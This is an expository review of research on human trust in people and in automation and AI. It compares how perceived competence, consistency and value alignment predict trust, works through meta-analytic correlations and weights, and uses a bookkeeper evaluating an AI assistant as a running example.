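# What keeps people trusting machines: perceived competence, behavioural consistency and value alignment as predictors of lasting trust

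## What trust is, and the qualities thought to sustain it

Psychologists, engineers and management scholars who study trust in machines ask when people will let a system act for them, whether it is an autopilot, a spam filter or an AI assistant. They took many of their ideas from earlier studies of trust between colleagues. Three perceptions recur in both literatures. People tend to trust another party when they think it is good at the task, behaves consistently and has aims that fit their own.

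A bookkeeper at a small firm, for example, has used an AI assistant for a month. It sorts supplier invoices almost without error, but it has given her two wrong answers about sales tax, one of which she caught only because a client complained. When she asked it the same question about depreciation on a Monday and a Thursday, she got different answers. It also keeps recommending a paid add-on from the assistant's maker. The trial ends on Friday, and she has to decide whether to keep using it.

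### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control them. For the bookkeeper, trust would mean being willing to let the assistant prepare the quarterly tax return without checking every line. The definition requires another party as well as a risk, so a farmer who plants a crop in the hope of rain takes a risk but does not, in this sense, trust the weather.

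Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party that seems to act with a will of its own, and it is unclear whether software fits that description. Lee and See (2004) avoided this problem in *Trust in automation*, a review that applied research on human trust to machines, by using "agent" to cover automation as well as people. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

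Perceived trustworthiness is the set of qualities a person believes the other party has. The bookkeeper believes the assistant is good with invoices and unreliable on tax, and she could be wrong about either. These beliefs influence trust but don't fully determine it. Dietz and Den Hartog (2006), in *Measuring Trust Inside Organisations*, pointed out that someone can judge another person trustworthy and still hold back, for instance because of how a third party would react. The bookkeeper might think the assistant could run the payroll but still not let it, because her boss would blame her for any mistakes.

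Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See described a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, but trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system without trusting it. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, noted that people may use an AI service they do not fully trust if they see no alternative. If the bookkeeper's firm has already cancelled its old software, she will be using the assistant next month whatever she thinks of it, and her usage figures will look the same as a satisfied customer's.

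Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. Lee and See used "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cited paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

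A single level of trust is unlikely to be right for a system that does some jobs better than others. Lee and See therefore asked how closely trust matches the capability of each function, and how quickly it follows changes in that capability. A bookkeeper whose software handles invoices more reliably than tax questions is well calibrated if she accepts the invoices without checking them but checks the tax answers. If an update improved the tax answers, she would have to adjust her trust in them.

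### Two models of what people look for

Mayer and colleagues reviewed the many qualities earlier writers had proposed and reduced them to three. Ability means the skills that let a party get things done in a particular domain. Benevolence is the belief that the party wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the belief that the party keeps to principles that person finds acceptable. They also included the trusting person's general propensity to trust others, which matters most when that person knows nothing yet about the other party.

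Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works may damage the employee's career by accident. An able and honest mentor with no particular attachment to the employee may report a mistake the employee confided, because the company would benefit from knowing. A perceived lack of any one quality can undermine trust, but they leave open how low one quality can fall before the others no longer make up for it.

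The model works as a loop. The perceived qualities and the person's propensity to trust together produce a level of trust. The person compares that level with the risk they see in the situation and goes ahead only if the trust is greater. The outcome then changes what they believe about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and so how much they trust it next time. The damage done by a wrong tax answer therefore depends on how the bookkeeper explains it. She might put it down to weak knowledge of tax, or she might suspect that the maker has left the free version poor in order to sell the add-on.

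Lee and See's model divides what a person can know about a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why someone built it and whether people are using it as its designers intended. Purpose is harder to apply to machines, since Lee and See held that automation has no intentions of its own. They argued that a machine still reflects its designers' intentions, and that people attribute motives to machines anyway, more readily when the machine talks.

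People also use one kind of information to guess at another, such as the method from the results or the purpose from the method. Trust suffers when these guesses conflict. It tends to be sturdier when it rests on several bases than when it rests on performance alone.

Both models fit roughly onto competence, consistency and value alignment.

| Perception | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | The bookkeeper's evidence |
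|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | Ability | Performance | Clean invoices, two wrong tax answers |
| Behavioural consistency | Part of integrity | Split between performance and process | Two different answers on depreciation |
| Perceived value alignment | Benevolence, and the rest of integrity | Mostly purpose, with acceptable principles under process | Repeated advice to buy the add-on |

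Only the top row shows a clear match. Behavioural consistency is not a separate category in either model, and the two models classify some ideas differently. One earlier theory had used "value congruence", the fit between an employee's values and those of the organisation. Mayer and colleagues treated this as a version of integrity, while Lee and See placed it under purpose and integrity under process. For Mayer and colleagues, an unreliable person is judged to have less integrity, whereas Lee and See counted reliability as performance.

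### What "integrity" mixes together

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "integrity", which has been used to cover both consistent behaviour and sound principles. Mayer and colleagues listed consistent past actions, a match between words and deeds, and a strong sense of justice among the things that make a person seem to have integrity. They recognised that inconsistency and unacceptable principles are different faults, but decided that only the overall level of perceived integrity mattered for trust, whatever had produced it. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) defined integrity by sound moral principles and then included consistency and promise fulfilment among its synonyms.

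Questionnaires about integrity also mix consistency with values. One widely used set of six questions about a company's top management covers whether managers stick to their word, whether their behaviour is consistent and whether the respondent likes their values. Researchers then combine the answers into one score. If the bookkeeper gave her assistant a middling score on such a scale, she might mean that it is well intentioned but erratic, or that it is consistent but working for somebody else. When a study using this kind of scale finds that integrity predicts trust, readers can't tell whether consistency or values predicted it, and a good deal of the evidence on both qualities comes in this form.

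A person can be predictable without being trusted. Mayer and colleagues described a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict this boss very well, so they keep bad news to themselves.

Some researchers have studied consistency and values separately. Simons, Leroy and colleagues (2015), in *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers*, pooled studies of "behavioural integrity", the perceived match between what a leader says and does, whatever the leader's values. They compared it with moral integrity, which requires acceptable values. Behavioural integrity had the stronger link with trust, contrary to their prediction. Tomlinson and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the trustworthiness–trust relationship*, measured ability, behavioural integrity, benevolence and shared values separately in two samples. Ability and behavioural integrity mattered more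 than shared values for trust based on reasoned judgement, a difference that a single integrity score would have partly hidden. For trust based on an emotional bond, benevolence mattered more than ability.

Better questions will not remove the overlap entirely, because people use consistency as evidence about values. Simons and colleagues described how an employee might notice that a manager says one thing and does another, conclude that the manager is not being honest, and infer that the manager's goals must conflict with the employee's own. The bookkeeper could similarly become suspicious of the assistant's maker after getting two different answers on depreciation, though chance variation in the assistant's output would explain the answers just as well.

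Dietz and Den Hartog proposed a simpler repair by adding predictability as a fourth quality. They defined it as consistency and regularity of behaviour, distinct from both competence and integrity. Toreini and colleagues adopted the four-part version for AI, partly because predictability draws attention to trust that has to last through an ongoing relationship. Mayer and colleagues had argued against equating predictability with trust, because a predictable party may be predictably selfish, or may behave well only because someone is watching. Their argument shows that predictability is not enough by itself, but it may still add to trust when a person already thinks the other party is able and well disposed. Testing this requires measuring predictability separately.

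### Initial and sustained trust

Initial trust is a person's trust in a system during their first encounters with it, when they have little to go on beyond reputation, first impressions and their own disposition. Sustained trust continues over repeated use, including after errors and changes to the system. Toreini and colleagues listed data breaches, privacy leaks and news of a company's bad practices among the events that can shift trust in an AI service after the initial phase, none of which need involve the user's own results.

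The importance of each quality may change as a relationship develops. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early on, because people can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more as direct experience builds up. The order may differ with machines. Lee and See contrasted research on couples, in which trust began with predictable behaviour and ended in something like faith, with an experiment on automation in which faith came first and predictability last. The operators in that experiment had read a description of what the automation was for, so they had a view of its purpose before they saw it do anything.

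Most studies measure only initial trust, or trust at a single moment in a longer relationship, largely for practical reasons. In a laboratory session, participants meet the system and rate it within an hour or so. Following the same people for a year costs far more, many of them drop out, and an AI product may itself have changed by the second round of questions. Surveying long-standing users is cheaper but misleading, because users who lost trust early have already left.

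Research on trust between people has the same gap. *The path(s) to employee trust in direct supervisor* noted that little was known about how the importance of each quality changes over time, and compared new working relationships with established ones. In both, employees trusted supervisors they saw as high in ability, benevolence and integrity. This finding does not help predict trust in an assistant that scores high on one quality and low on another.

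### How researchers measure trust

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, for example by asking how far people agree that they would hand a system an important task without being able to monitor it. Mayer and colleagues argued that measuring this willingness requires a survey or a similar method, because it is a state of mind that an observer cannot see. The surveys vary a lot in quality. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed questionnaires on trust in automation and found that many researchers had written their own, which makes results hard to compare. Single-question measures were still common. Researchers also defined trust differently, as an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a willingness, a form of confidence or reliance itself.

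A behavioural measure of trust records how often people accept a recommendation, hand over control, or check the work. In one experiment described by Lee and See, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump. Some believed they were delegating to an automatic controller and others to a human operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants believed the controller was automatic.

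Self-reports and behavioural measures of trust can also conflict. Lee and See cited work in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, then neglected the automated aids more. Behaviour shows what people will actually risk, but it also reflects habit, workload and company rules. Dietz and Den Hartog went further than Mayer and colleagues by treating the action as part of trust itself, so the choice of measure depends partly on a disputed definition.

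Researchers usually report the link between a quality and trust as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. When users rate an assistant's competence and their trust in it, the correlation is 1 if trust rises in strict proportion to rated competence, and 0 if trust shows no tendency to rise or fall with it. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation.

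Careless or ambiguous answers push correlations towards zero. Many studies correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. Reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.45 becomes about 0.60.

A correlation does not show what causes what. The bookkeeper may trust the assistant because she finds it competent, or she may excuse its mistakes because she already trusts it. A correlation also does not show whether the trust is deserved. Toreini and colleagues distinguished trustworthiness, which requires properties that justify trust, from trust itself, which people may give for other reasons. For example, Lee and See reported that people more readily accept software whose manner resembles their own. Dominant users like to read "You should definitely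 do this", while submissive users prefer a gentler "Perhaps". Rewording a wrong tax answer to suit the bookkeeper's temperament could therefore raise her trust in it without making it correct.

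## Trust between people: how much each quality contributes

Most of the figures on how much each quality matters come from workplaces, where researchers have long asked employees what they think of their bosses and colleagues. Colquitt and colleagues gathered 132 independent samples of adults in task-focused settings. They sorted each study's measures into ability, benevolence, integrity, a general disposition to trust people, and trust itself, then averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight.

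| Predictor | Observed correlation with trust | Corrected correlation | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.55 | 0.67 | 18 | 3,885 |
| Benevolence | 0.52 | 0.63 | 20 | 3,326 |
| Integrity | 0.53 | 0.62 | 35 | 7,284 |
| Disposition to trust | 0.20 | 0.27 | 10 | 1,514 |

The averages for the three perceived qualities are nearly equal. Their 95% confidence intervals (the ranges in which the true averages plausibly lie) overlap almost completely. For the observed figures, the interval is 0.51 to 0.59 for ability and 0.48 to 0.58 for integrity. This table alone is not enough to tell which quality matters most.

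Colquitt and colleagues then put all four predictors into one equation to estimate how much trust differs with each when the others stay fixed. The weights were 0.39 for ability, 0.26 for benevolence, 0.15 for integrity and 0.12 for disposition. Ability's weight is more than twice integrity's, although their correlations with trust differ by only 0.05.

### Why near-equal correlations give unequal weights

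People who think well of someone in one respect usually think well of them in others. In the pooled data, ability correlated 0.62 with benevolence and 0.66 with integrity, and benevolence correlated 0.68 with integrity. Disposition to trust correlated only weakly with all three (0.15 with ability, 0.20 with benevolence and 0.29 with integrity).

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm also uses an outside accountant, and she rates the accountant's ability one standard deviation above average. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread; roughly one rating in six lies more than one standard deviation above the average.) If nothing else is known about her, the best guess is that her trust in the accountant is 0.67 standard deviations above average. But that guess takes in more than ability. Someone who gives a high rating for ability probably gives high ratings for the other qualities too: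 on average 0.62 above the mean for benevolence and 0.66 for integrity, with her own disposition to trust 0.15 above. Multiplying each of these by its unique weight gives

0.39 + (0.62 × 0.26) + (0.66 × 0.15) + (0.15 × 0.12) = 0.67.

The same sum for a high integrity rating is

0.15 + (0.66 × 0.39) + (0.68 × 0.26) + (0.29 × 0.12) = 0.62.

Perceived ability, kindness and integrity have similar overall correlations with trust, but they differ in how much of that correlation they share with the other qualities. Most of integrity's correlation with trust arises because people who seem honest also tend to seem able and kind.

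| Predictor | Its own weight | From overlap with the others | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Benevolence | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Disposition to trust | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The weight therefore measures something narrower than the correlation does. If the bookkeeper found two accountants equally kind and principled, but rated one a standard deviation higher for ability, the equation predicts that she would trust that one 0.39 standard deviations more.

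The equation also gives the share of the variation in trust that the predictors account for together. Multiplying each weight by the matching correlation and adding up gives

(0.39 × 0.67) + (0.26 × 0.63) + (0.15 × 0.62) + (0.12 × 0.27) = 0.55,

or about 55%. Ability alone accounts for 0.67 squared, about 45%. Knowing the other three things about a person's ratings adds only ten percentage points.

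Ability is less dominant than this suggests, because benevolence and integrity together account for about 47% of the variance in trust without it, slightly more than ability does by itself. With all three qualities in the equation, ability uniquely explains about 7 percentage points, benevolence 3 and integrity less than 2. Another 42 points or so are shared between the qualities and can't be attributed to any single one from these data.

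All of these shares are corrected for measurement error. In the uncorrected questionnaire ratings, ability correlates with trust at 0.55, so it statistically accounts for about 30% of the variation in trust (0.55 squared).

### Is ability the most reliable predictor?

Ability has the largest unique weight in these results, and researchers often cite them as showing that competence is the main source of trust or its most reliable predictor. "Most reliable" is misleading, though, because ability does not come out ahead in every comparison. Colquitt and colleagues broke the corrected correlations down by how the original studies had measured trust and by whom the participants were judging.

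| Group of studies | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust measured as willingness to be vulnerable | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Trust measured as positive expectations | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Trust measured by asking directly "how much do you trust" | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Trust in leaders | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Trust in coworkers | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

Ability doesn't rank first in any of the first three rows. Where trust was measured as willingness to be vulnerable, which is how Mayer and colleagues defined it, integrity had the highest correlation. Colquitt and colleagues concluded that the type of measure made little difference, because most of the confidence intervals overlapped. Some cells also rest on very few studies (four for the 0.79). These are fair reasons not to read much into any one reversal, or into ability's small lead in the overall figures.

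The biggest gap in the table is between integrity in leaders and integrity in coworkers. Colquitt and colleagues suggested that fairness and promise-keeping stand out more when the other person has power over you, since a boss can do more harm than a coworker by breaking a promise, for example about your pay. This explanation is plausible, but the coworker figure is weak evidence for it. The figure comes from four samples with 897 people in total, and the results varied so widely (a standard deviation of 0.48 around an average of 0.13) that integrity could matter a great deal in some groups of coworkers and not at all in others.

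Knoll and Gill (2011), in *Antecedents of trust in supervisors, subordinates, and peers*, asked the same 187 human resources professionals about all three kinds of relationship instead of comparing different samples. They too found that the relative importance of ability, benevolence and integrity depended on who was judging whom.

Small differences like these matter because the unique weights are sensitive to them. Colquitt and colleagues calculated one set of weights from the overall correlations. If we instead use the correlations for leaders, assume the same overlap among the three qualities, and leave out disposition, the weight for integrity rises from 0.19 to 0.29 and the weight for benevolence falls from 0.27 to 0.21, which reverses their order. Ability still has the largest weight, at 0.36. A change of 0.05 in one correlation is enough to cause most of this shift.

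The kind of work may matter too. In manufacturing jobs, the observed correlation with trust was 0.64 for ability and 0.30 for integrity. In managerial jobs, it was 0.41 for ability and 0.65 for integrity. The managerial figure for integrity comes from two samples with 141 people in total, and Colquitt and colleagues suggested the contrast only as something to investigate. But chance and measurement error explained less than a tenth of the variation between studies in ability's correlation with trust, and about 4% in integrity's. Nearly all the rest presumably comes from real differences between the people, jobs and questionnaires. An average weight of 0.39 describes all the studies together, and the weight in a particular office could be quite different.

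### From trust to taking a risk

Trust is a willingness to take risks with someone, and people who trust more tend to take more of those risks. Colquitt and colleagues defined risk-taking to include delegating an important task, sharing information openly, deciding not to monitor someone and turning down safeguards. Across 13 samples and 1,384 people, the corrected correlation between trust and risk-taking was 0.42, which is moderately strong but leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour not explained by trust.

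The correlation between trust and risk-taking depended somewhat on how researchers asked about trust. Measures of expectations and of willingness to be vulnerable each correlated 0.39 with risk-taking, while direct questions about how much people trusted someone correlated only 0.20. Each of these figures comes from four samples or fewer. People may use the word "trust" for a general warmth towards a colleague, which is less predictive of whether they would let that colleague manage the accounts.

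In the model of Mayer and colleagues, the perceived qualities affect risk-taking only through trust. Colquitt and colleagues compared a model with that restriction to one in which each quality could also be linked directly to behaviour, and the second fitted the data better. Trust had a weight of 0.25 in predicting risk-taking, while ability and integrity had direct weights of 0.12 and 0.15. Predicting reliance therefore requires knowing what people believe about the other party as well as how much they trust it. For example, if two people trust a colleague equally, the one who thinks the colleague more able may still delegate more.

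### Keeping one's word and sharing values

The integrity score in all these figures combines promise-keeping, fairness and acceptable values. *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers* covers only the match between a leader's words and deeds. Simons and colleagues excluded 54 articles that measured something else or mixed in questions about ethics, which left 35 samples from 21 studies. The match had a corrected correlation of 0.78 with trust in the leader, compared with the 0.67 that Colquitt and colleagues found for integrity in leaders. The results varied a lot between settings, but the researchers estimated that the correlation would be above 0.52 in nearly all of them.

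They had expected the opposite because they thought moral failings provoke stronger feelings than missed commitments. They later suggested that people deciding whether to trust a boss mostly want to know whether they can believe what the boss says next, and a record of kept promises bears directly on that. A boss's moral conduct may have little to do with what an employee is relying on. For an employee who has been promised Friday off, the boss's record of keeping promises matters more than the boss's generosity to charity.

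If that is right, though, part of the 0.78 may come from overlap between the questions. Asking whether your manager will do what they say is close to asking whether you trust them, and answers to two similar questions will correlate whatever the manager is like. The 0.78 is also a simple correlation. Integrity's 0.62 shrank to a weight of 0.15 once ability and benevolence were in the equation, and the 0.78 would shrink too, though the pooled studies don't show by how much. Comparing it with ability's 0.39 therefore doesn't show that consistency matters twice as much.

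A fairer comparison requires measuring all the qualities in the same people. Tomlinson and his co-authors did this in *Revisiting the trustworthiness–trust relationship*, using relative weights analysis, which is designed for overlapping predictors. It replaces the original predictors with uncorrelated stand-ins that resemble them as closely as possible, calculates how much each stand-in explains, and converts the results into shares for the originals. This divides up the jointly explained variation that an ordinary equation leaves unassigned, like the 42 points in the earlier example.

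The researchers predicted that ability and behavioural integrity would matter most for cognition-based trust, a reasoned judgement that someone is dependable. They expected benevolence and shared values to matter most for affect-based trust, an emotional bond of mutual care. The results largely matched these predictions, and the pattern changed little when participants judged a different kind of person.

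Of the three perceptions that this literature shares with research on machines, competence and consistency rank together ahead of value alignment in this result, at least for trust based on judgement. It is less clear whether shared values produce emotional trust. Tomlinson and his co-authors expected them to, but the advantage they reported for that kind of trust was of benevolence over ability. Benevolence differs from shared values, since a colleague may be devoted to you and still disagree with you about what matters at work.

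Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, concluded that common scales for the two kinds of trust do not properly measure either thought or feeling. They had experts examine the wording of five scales and pooled 184 studies that used the distinction. They argued that scales for affect-based trust mostly measure what people believe about a relationship, such as whether the other person would respond with concern, and barely measure emotion or mood. They also cited an earlier meta-analysis of teams in which the two kinds of trust correlated 0.76, which makes it doubtful that respondents tell them apart.

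This weakens the findings on what predicts each kind of trust. If cognition-based trust means believing that someone is dependable, behavioural integrity is bound to predict it, because keeping one's word is part of being dependable. Likewise, benevolence is bound to predict a form of trust defined by mutual care. The ranking of shared values among the predictors is more informative, since neither definition includes them.

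### Can competence make up for bad character?

The equation that produced the weights adds the qualities together, so more of one can make up for less of another. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks an accountant is brilliant but crooked, with ability two standard deviations above average, integrity two below, and everything else average. The predicted trust is (2 × 0.39) − (2 × 0.15), or 0.48 standard deviations above average. The equation therefore predicts that she will trust this accountant more than one of average ability and integrity.

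Hardly anyone would behave like that, but this is hard to show with surveys of employees. Employers try not to hire incompetent people, and rules and supervision restrain dishonest ones. Respondents therefore rarely have someone who is both highly competent and clearly dishonest to rate, so the equation extrapolates a straight line to cases with little data.

Four experiments, with about 2,500 participants in total, altered a standard trust game to create the missing combinations. In the usual version, a sender gives some of their money to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver chooses whether to share the proceeds. This tests only whether the receiver is decent. The altered version also tested competence by making the receiver solve a numerical puzzle. If the receiver succeeded, the money was multiplied by eight, and if they failed, it was all lost. Before attempting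 the puzzle, receivers secretly committed to returning either half the proceeds or nothing.

Senders saw how the receiver had done on earlier puzzles and whether the receiver had shared in an earlier game. They didn't know that the receiver was a computer program. Using a program let the experimenters pair high or low competence with high or low character. The first experiment used 328 students and imaginary money. The others recruited participants online and gave them ten tickets for a real prize draw.

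| Average amount passed, out of 10 | Generous and competent | Generous but incompetent | Ungenerous but competent | Ungenerous and incompetent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 4.29 | 3.11 | 1.98 | 2.06 |
| Third experiment, after one round with the receiver | 6.06 | 2.80 | 2.06 | 1.86 |
| Fourth experiment, after one round, with a guaranteed share | 6.71 | 3.81 | 5.86 | 2.82 |

In the first three experiments, people passed more to a receiver who was good at puzzles than to one who wasn't only if the receiver also had a record of sharing. The fourth experiment limited how badly the receiver could behave by allowing only two choices, returning half or returning a quarter. Competence then raised the amount people passed by about three tickets, whichever the receiver chose. The experimenters proposed that workplaces resemble the fourth experiment, because contracts and professional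 standards guarantee a minimum of decent behaviour and employees can therefore concentrate on ability. That would explain why surveys find that each quality adds to trust separately.

The payoffs of the game explain much of this without any special psychology. A sender earns nothing from a receiver who keeps all the proceeds, however good the receiver is at puzzles, so sending that person more money would be a mistake. In the fourth experiment, a competent but less generous receiver still doubled the sender's stake, and people sent more, on this reading because of what they stood to earn.

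But good character attracted some extra trust even when the receiver would fail the puzzle and return nothing. In the first experiment, people passed 3.11 euros to generous but incompetent receivers and 2.06 euros to ungenerous, incompetent ones. Competence without good character attracted no extra trust. This difference is the best evidence in these experiments that people give character a kind of priority.

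The priority of character over competence isn't absolute, either. In the third experiment, participants rated their willingness to rely on the receiver after playing a round with them. On a seven-point scale, they gave a competent but ungenerous receiver an average of 2.93, and an incompetent, ungenerous one 2.51. So competence made people more willing to rely on an ungenerous receiver, but it didn't lead them to send more tickets. The experiments also treated "character" mainly as benevolence, with questions about whether the receiver cared for the sender's interests, so they provide little evidence about promise-keeping or shared principles.

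Surveys that look for combinations of qualities have reached mixed conclusions. *Effects of benevolence, integrity, and ability on trust‐in‐supervisor* found that employees trusted a supervisor only if they saw the supervisor as benevolent and also as high in integrity or ability. *The path(s) to employee trust in direct supervisor* identified three combinations that were each enough for high trust. One was a high rating on all three qualities. The other two paired high ability with either integrity or benevolence, and applied to established relationships with employees who were trusting by disposition. Benevolence was therefore essential in the first study, whereas ability was the quality common to all three combinations in the second. Both studies found that no quality is enough by itself, which a model that only adds up the effects of each quality can't represent.

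### How far the figures hold up

*How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), a larger meta-analysis, drew 2,185 results from 338 works published between 1974 and 2018. Among the characteristics of the person being judged, transparency had the highest correlation with perceived trustworthiness, at 0.48, followed by a measure of integrity at 0.47 and expertise at 0.41. The correlation for reliability was 0.32. These correlations are lower than the corrected figures from Colquitt and colleagues, and competence does not rank first.

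For supervisors alone, the order was different. Expertise and reliability were both at 0.57, and integrity was at 0.56. When supervisors judged subordinates, reliability was at 0.58 and performance at 0.38. Supervisors seem to value steady work more than occasional brilliance, although the two figures come from different sets of studies. Hancock and colleagues did not hold the qualities constant against one another, so their results support the view that all of them are associated with trust but cannot confirm how much each contributes independently. Disposition to trust was again a weak predictor, at 0.22.

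Only 60 of the 2,185 results came from experiments, in which researchers change something and see whether trust changes. The comparisons included more and less experienced people, members of one's own group and outsiders, and high and low stakes. Only two of the ten comparisons showed a statistically significant average effect. A good reputation raised trust by 0.37 standard deviations, and closeness to the other person raised it by 0.22.

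Those effects are much smaller than the correlations. Belonging to the same group had a correlation of 0.57 with trust in the questionnaire studies. In the experiments it made a difference of 0.21 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, and that difference could have been due to chance. Some of the gap may come from the artificial settings, since learning that a stranger supports the same team creates a weaker bond than working in the same department for ten years. The rest of the gap suggests that questionnaires make the causes of trust look stronger than they are.

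Colquitt and colleagues acknowledged two reasons why this could happen. First, in many of the studies they pooled, the same employee rated the boss's ability, the boss's integrity and their own trust in the boss in a single questionnaire. A recent pay rise may lead an employee to give higher ratings on everything, and a recent argument may lead to lower ones. Either way, the answers move together, which inflates the correlations between each quality and trust, and among the qualities themselves. Second, because everything was measured at once, employees may already have trusted the boss and let that trust influence their ratings of the boss's qualities.

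The correlations with disposition suggest the same problem. People who are more inclined to trust others in general also gave higher ratings for integrity (0.29) and, to a lesser extent, ability (0.15). Employees can check ability against results but usually have to infer honesty, so their own outlook can affect that judgment more. Separating these influences requires measuring the same relationships repeatedly, as Colquitt and Rodell did in their study of supervisors, *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, or running experiments that vary one quality at a time.

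## Trust in automation and AI: does the same ranking hold?

Perceived ability predicts trust in AI about as strongly as it predicts trust between people. Perceived benevolence and integrity seem to predict trust in AI much less well, though there is less evidence for this. The comparison was hard to make before 2025 because earlier meta-analyses of trust in machines mostly compared how much trust depended on the machine, the user and the setting.

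### Early findings on robots and automation

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 empirical studies of trust in robots. Ten papers supplied correlations and 11 supplied experimental results. The robot's performance, including its reliability and false-alarm rate, had an average correlation of 0.34 with trust. The average correlations for user characteristics (0.09) and environmental characteristics (0.11) were too uncertain to rule out zero.

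"Performance" here covers consistency as well as competence. Hancock and colleagues described SWORD, a military robot sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to operate safely. They may have doubted that it could do the job or simply found it unpredictable.

*Evolving Trust in Robots* later expanded this analysis, and *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended it to automated systems of all kinds. In 16 studies that reported correlations, trust had an average correlation of 0.41 with features of the automation and 0.16 with features of the user. The gap almost disappeared in the experimental comparisons, where features of the automation made a difference of 0.53 standard deviations to trust and features of the user made a difference of 0.49.

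*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* did the same for AI, using 65 articles. The AI's reliability predicted trust, but so did anthropomorphism, meaning how human the system seems. A friendly voice can therefore raise trust in a system without improving its answers. The article suggested that designers could use its findings to raise or lower trust "as they require", which would also help vendors who want to oversell a system.

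### Ability, benevolence and integrity in AI

In a doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, Yu (2025) pooled 592 results from 104 articles and reported the three qualities separately. The search for articles ended in April 2023, before much research on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) had appeared. The table compares Yu's corrected correlations with those that Colquitt and colleagues found for trust between people.

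| Quality | Trust between people | Trust in AI | 95% confidence interval for AI | AI studies | Participants in AI studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 8 | 2,389 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 | 6 | 759 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 | 12 | 2,623 |

Ability correlates with trust nearly as strongly for AI as for people. Benevolence and integrity correlate much more weakly with trust in AI, and their confidence intervals for AI end well below the figures for people. If these numbers are right, people care as much about a machine's competence as a colleague's, but less about its character.

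Yu also estimated how much the true correlations vary between settings. In 80% of settings, the correlation with trust should lie between 0.56 and 0.85 for ability, and between −0.08 and 0.49 for integrity. The whole range for ability is above the range for integrity. Although the average correlation for integrity is 0.20, integrity might be irrelevant to trust in some systems and moderately important in others.

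The order of benevolence and integrity is much less certain. Some studies did not report the questionnaire reliabilities needed to correct for measurement error, and others used a single question, for which the usual reliability statistic does not exist. Yu substituted the average reliability from other studies or, for single questions, a perfect reliability of 1. Without these studies, benevolence and integrity both have a correlation of 0.26. Ability stays at 0.70, but that figure is then based on three studies with 586 people.

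To turn these correlations into unique weights, like those for people, we need the correlations among the three qualities, which Yu does not give for AI. To see how much they matter, we can assume that the qualities overlap as much for AI as they do for people. Ability would then have a weight of 1.03, benevolence −0.08 and integrity −0.43. Taken literally, these weights mean that people would trust the more honest of two equally capable and well-meaning systems less.

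That is hard to believe. The qualities probably overlap less for AI, or the three correlations don't fit together because they come from different sets of studies. With half as much overlap, ability's weight would be about 0.70 and the other two would be close to zero. Ability has by far the largest weight in both calculations, but neither gives a usable estimate for integrity.

Judgements of an AI's competence and character overlap somewhat. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) examined an AI assistant built into an online platform. People who thought the assistant was intelligent rated it higher for ability (a standardised weight of 0.65), but also for integrity (0.49) and benevolence (0.36). The bookkeeper may likewise think her assistant somewhat more honest because it handles invoices well.

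### Why character may count for less

Much software, such as a program that sorts X-rays, has no obvious motives, so most users will give it similar, middling ratings for benevolence. Ratings that barely vary can't correlate strongly with trust, even if users would care a great deal about the software's aims once they had reason to doubt them. Correcting for measurement error does not fix this.

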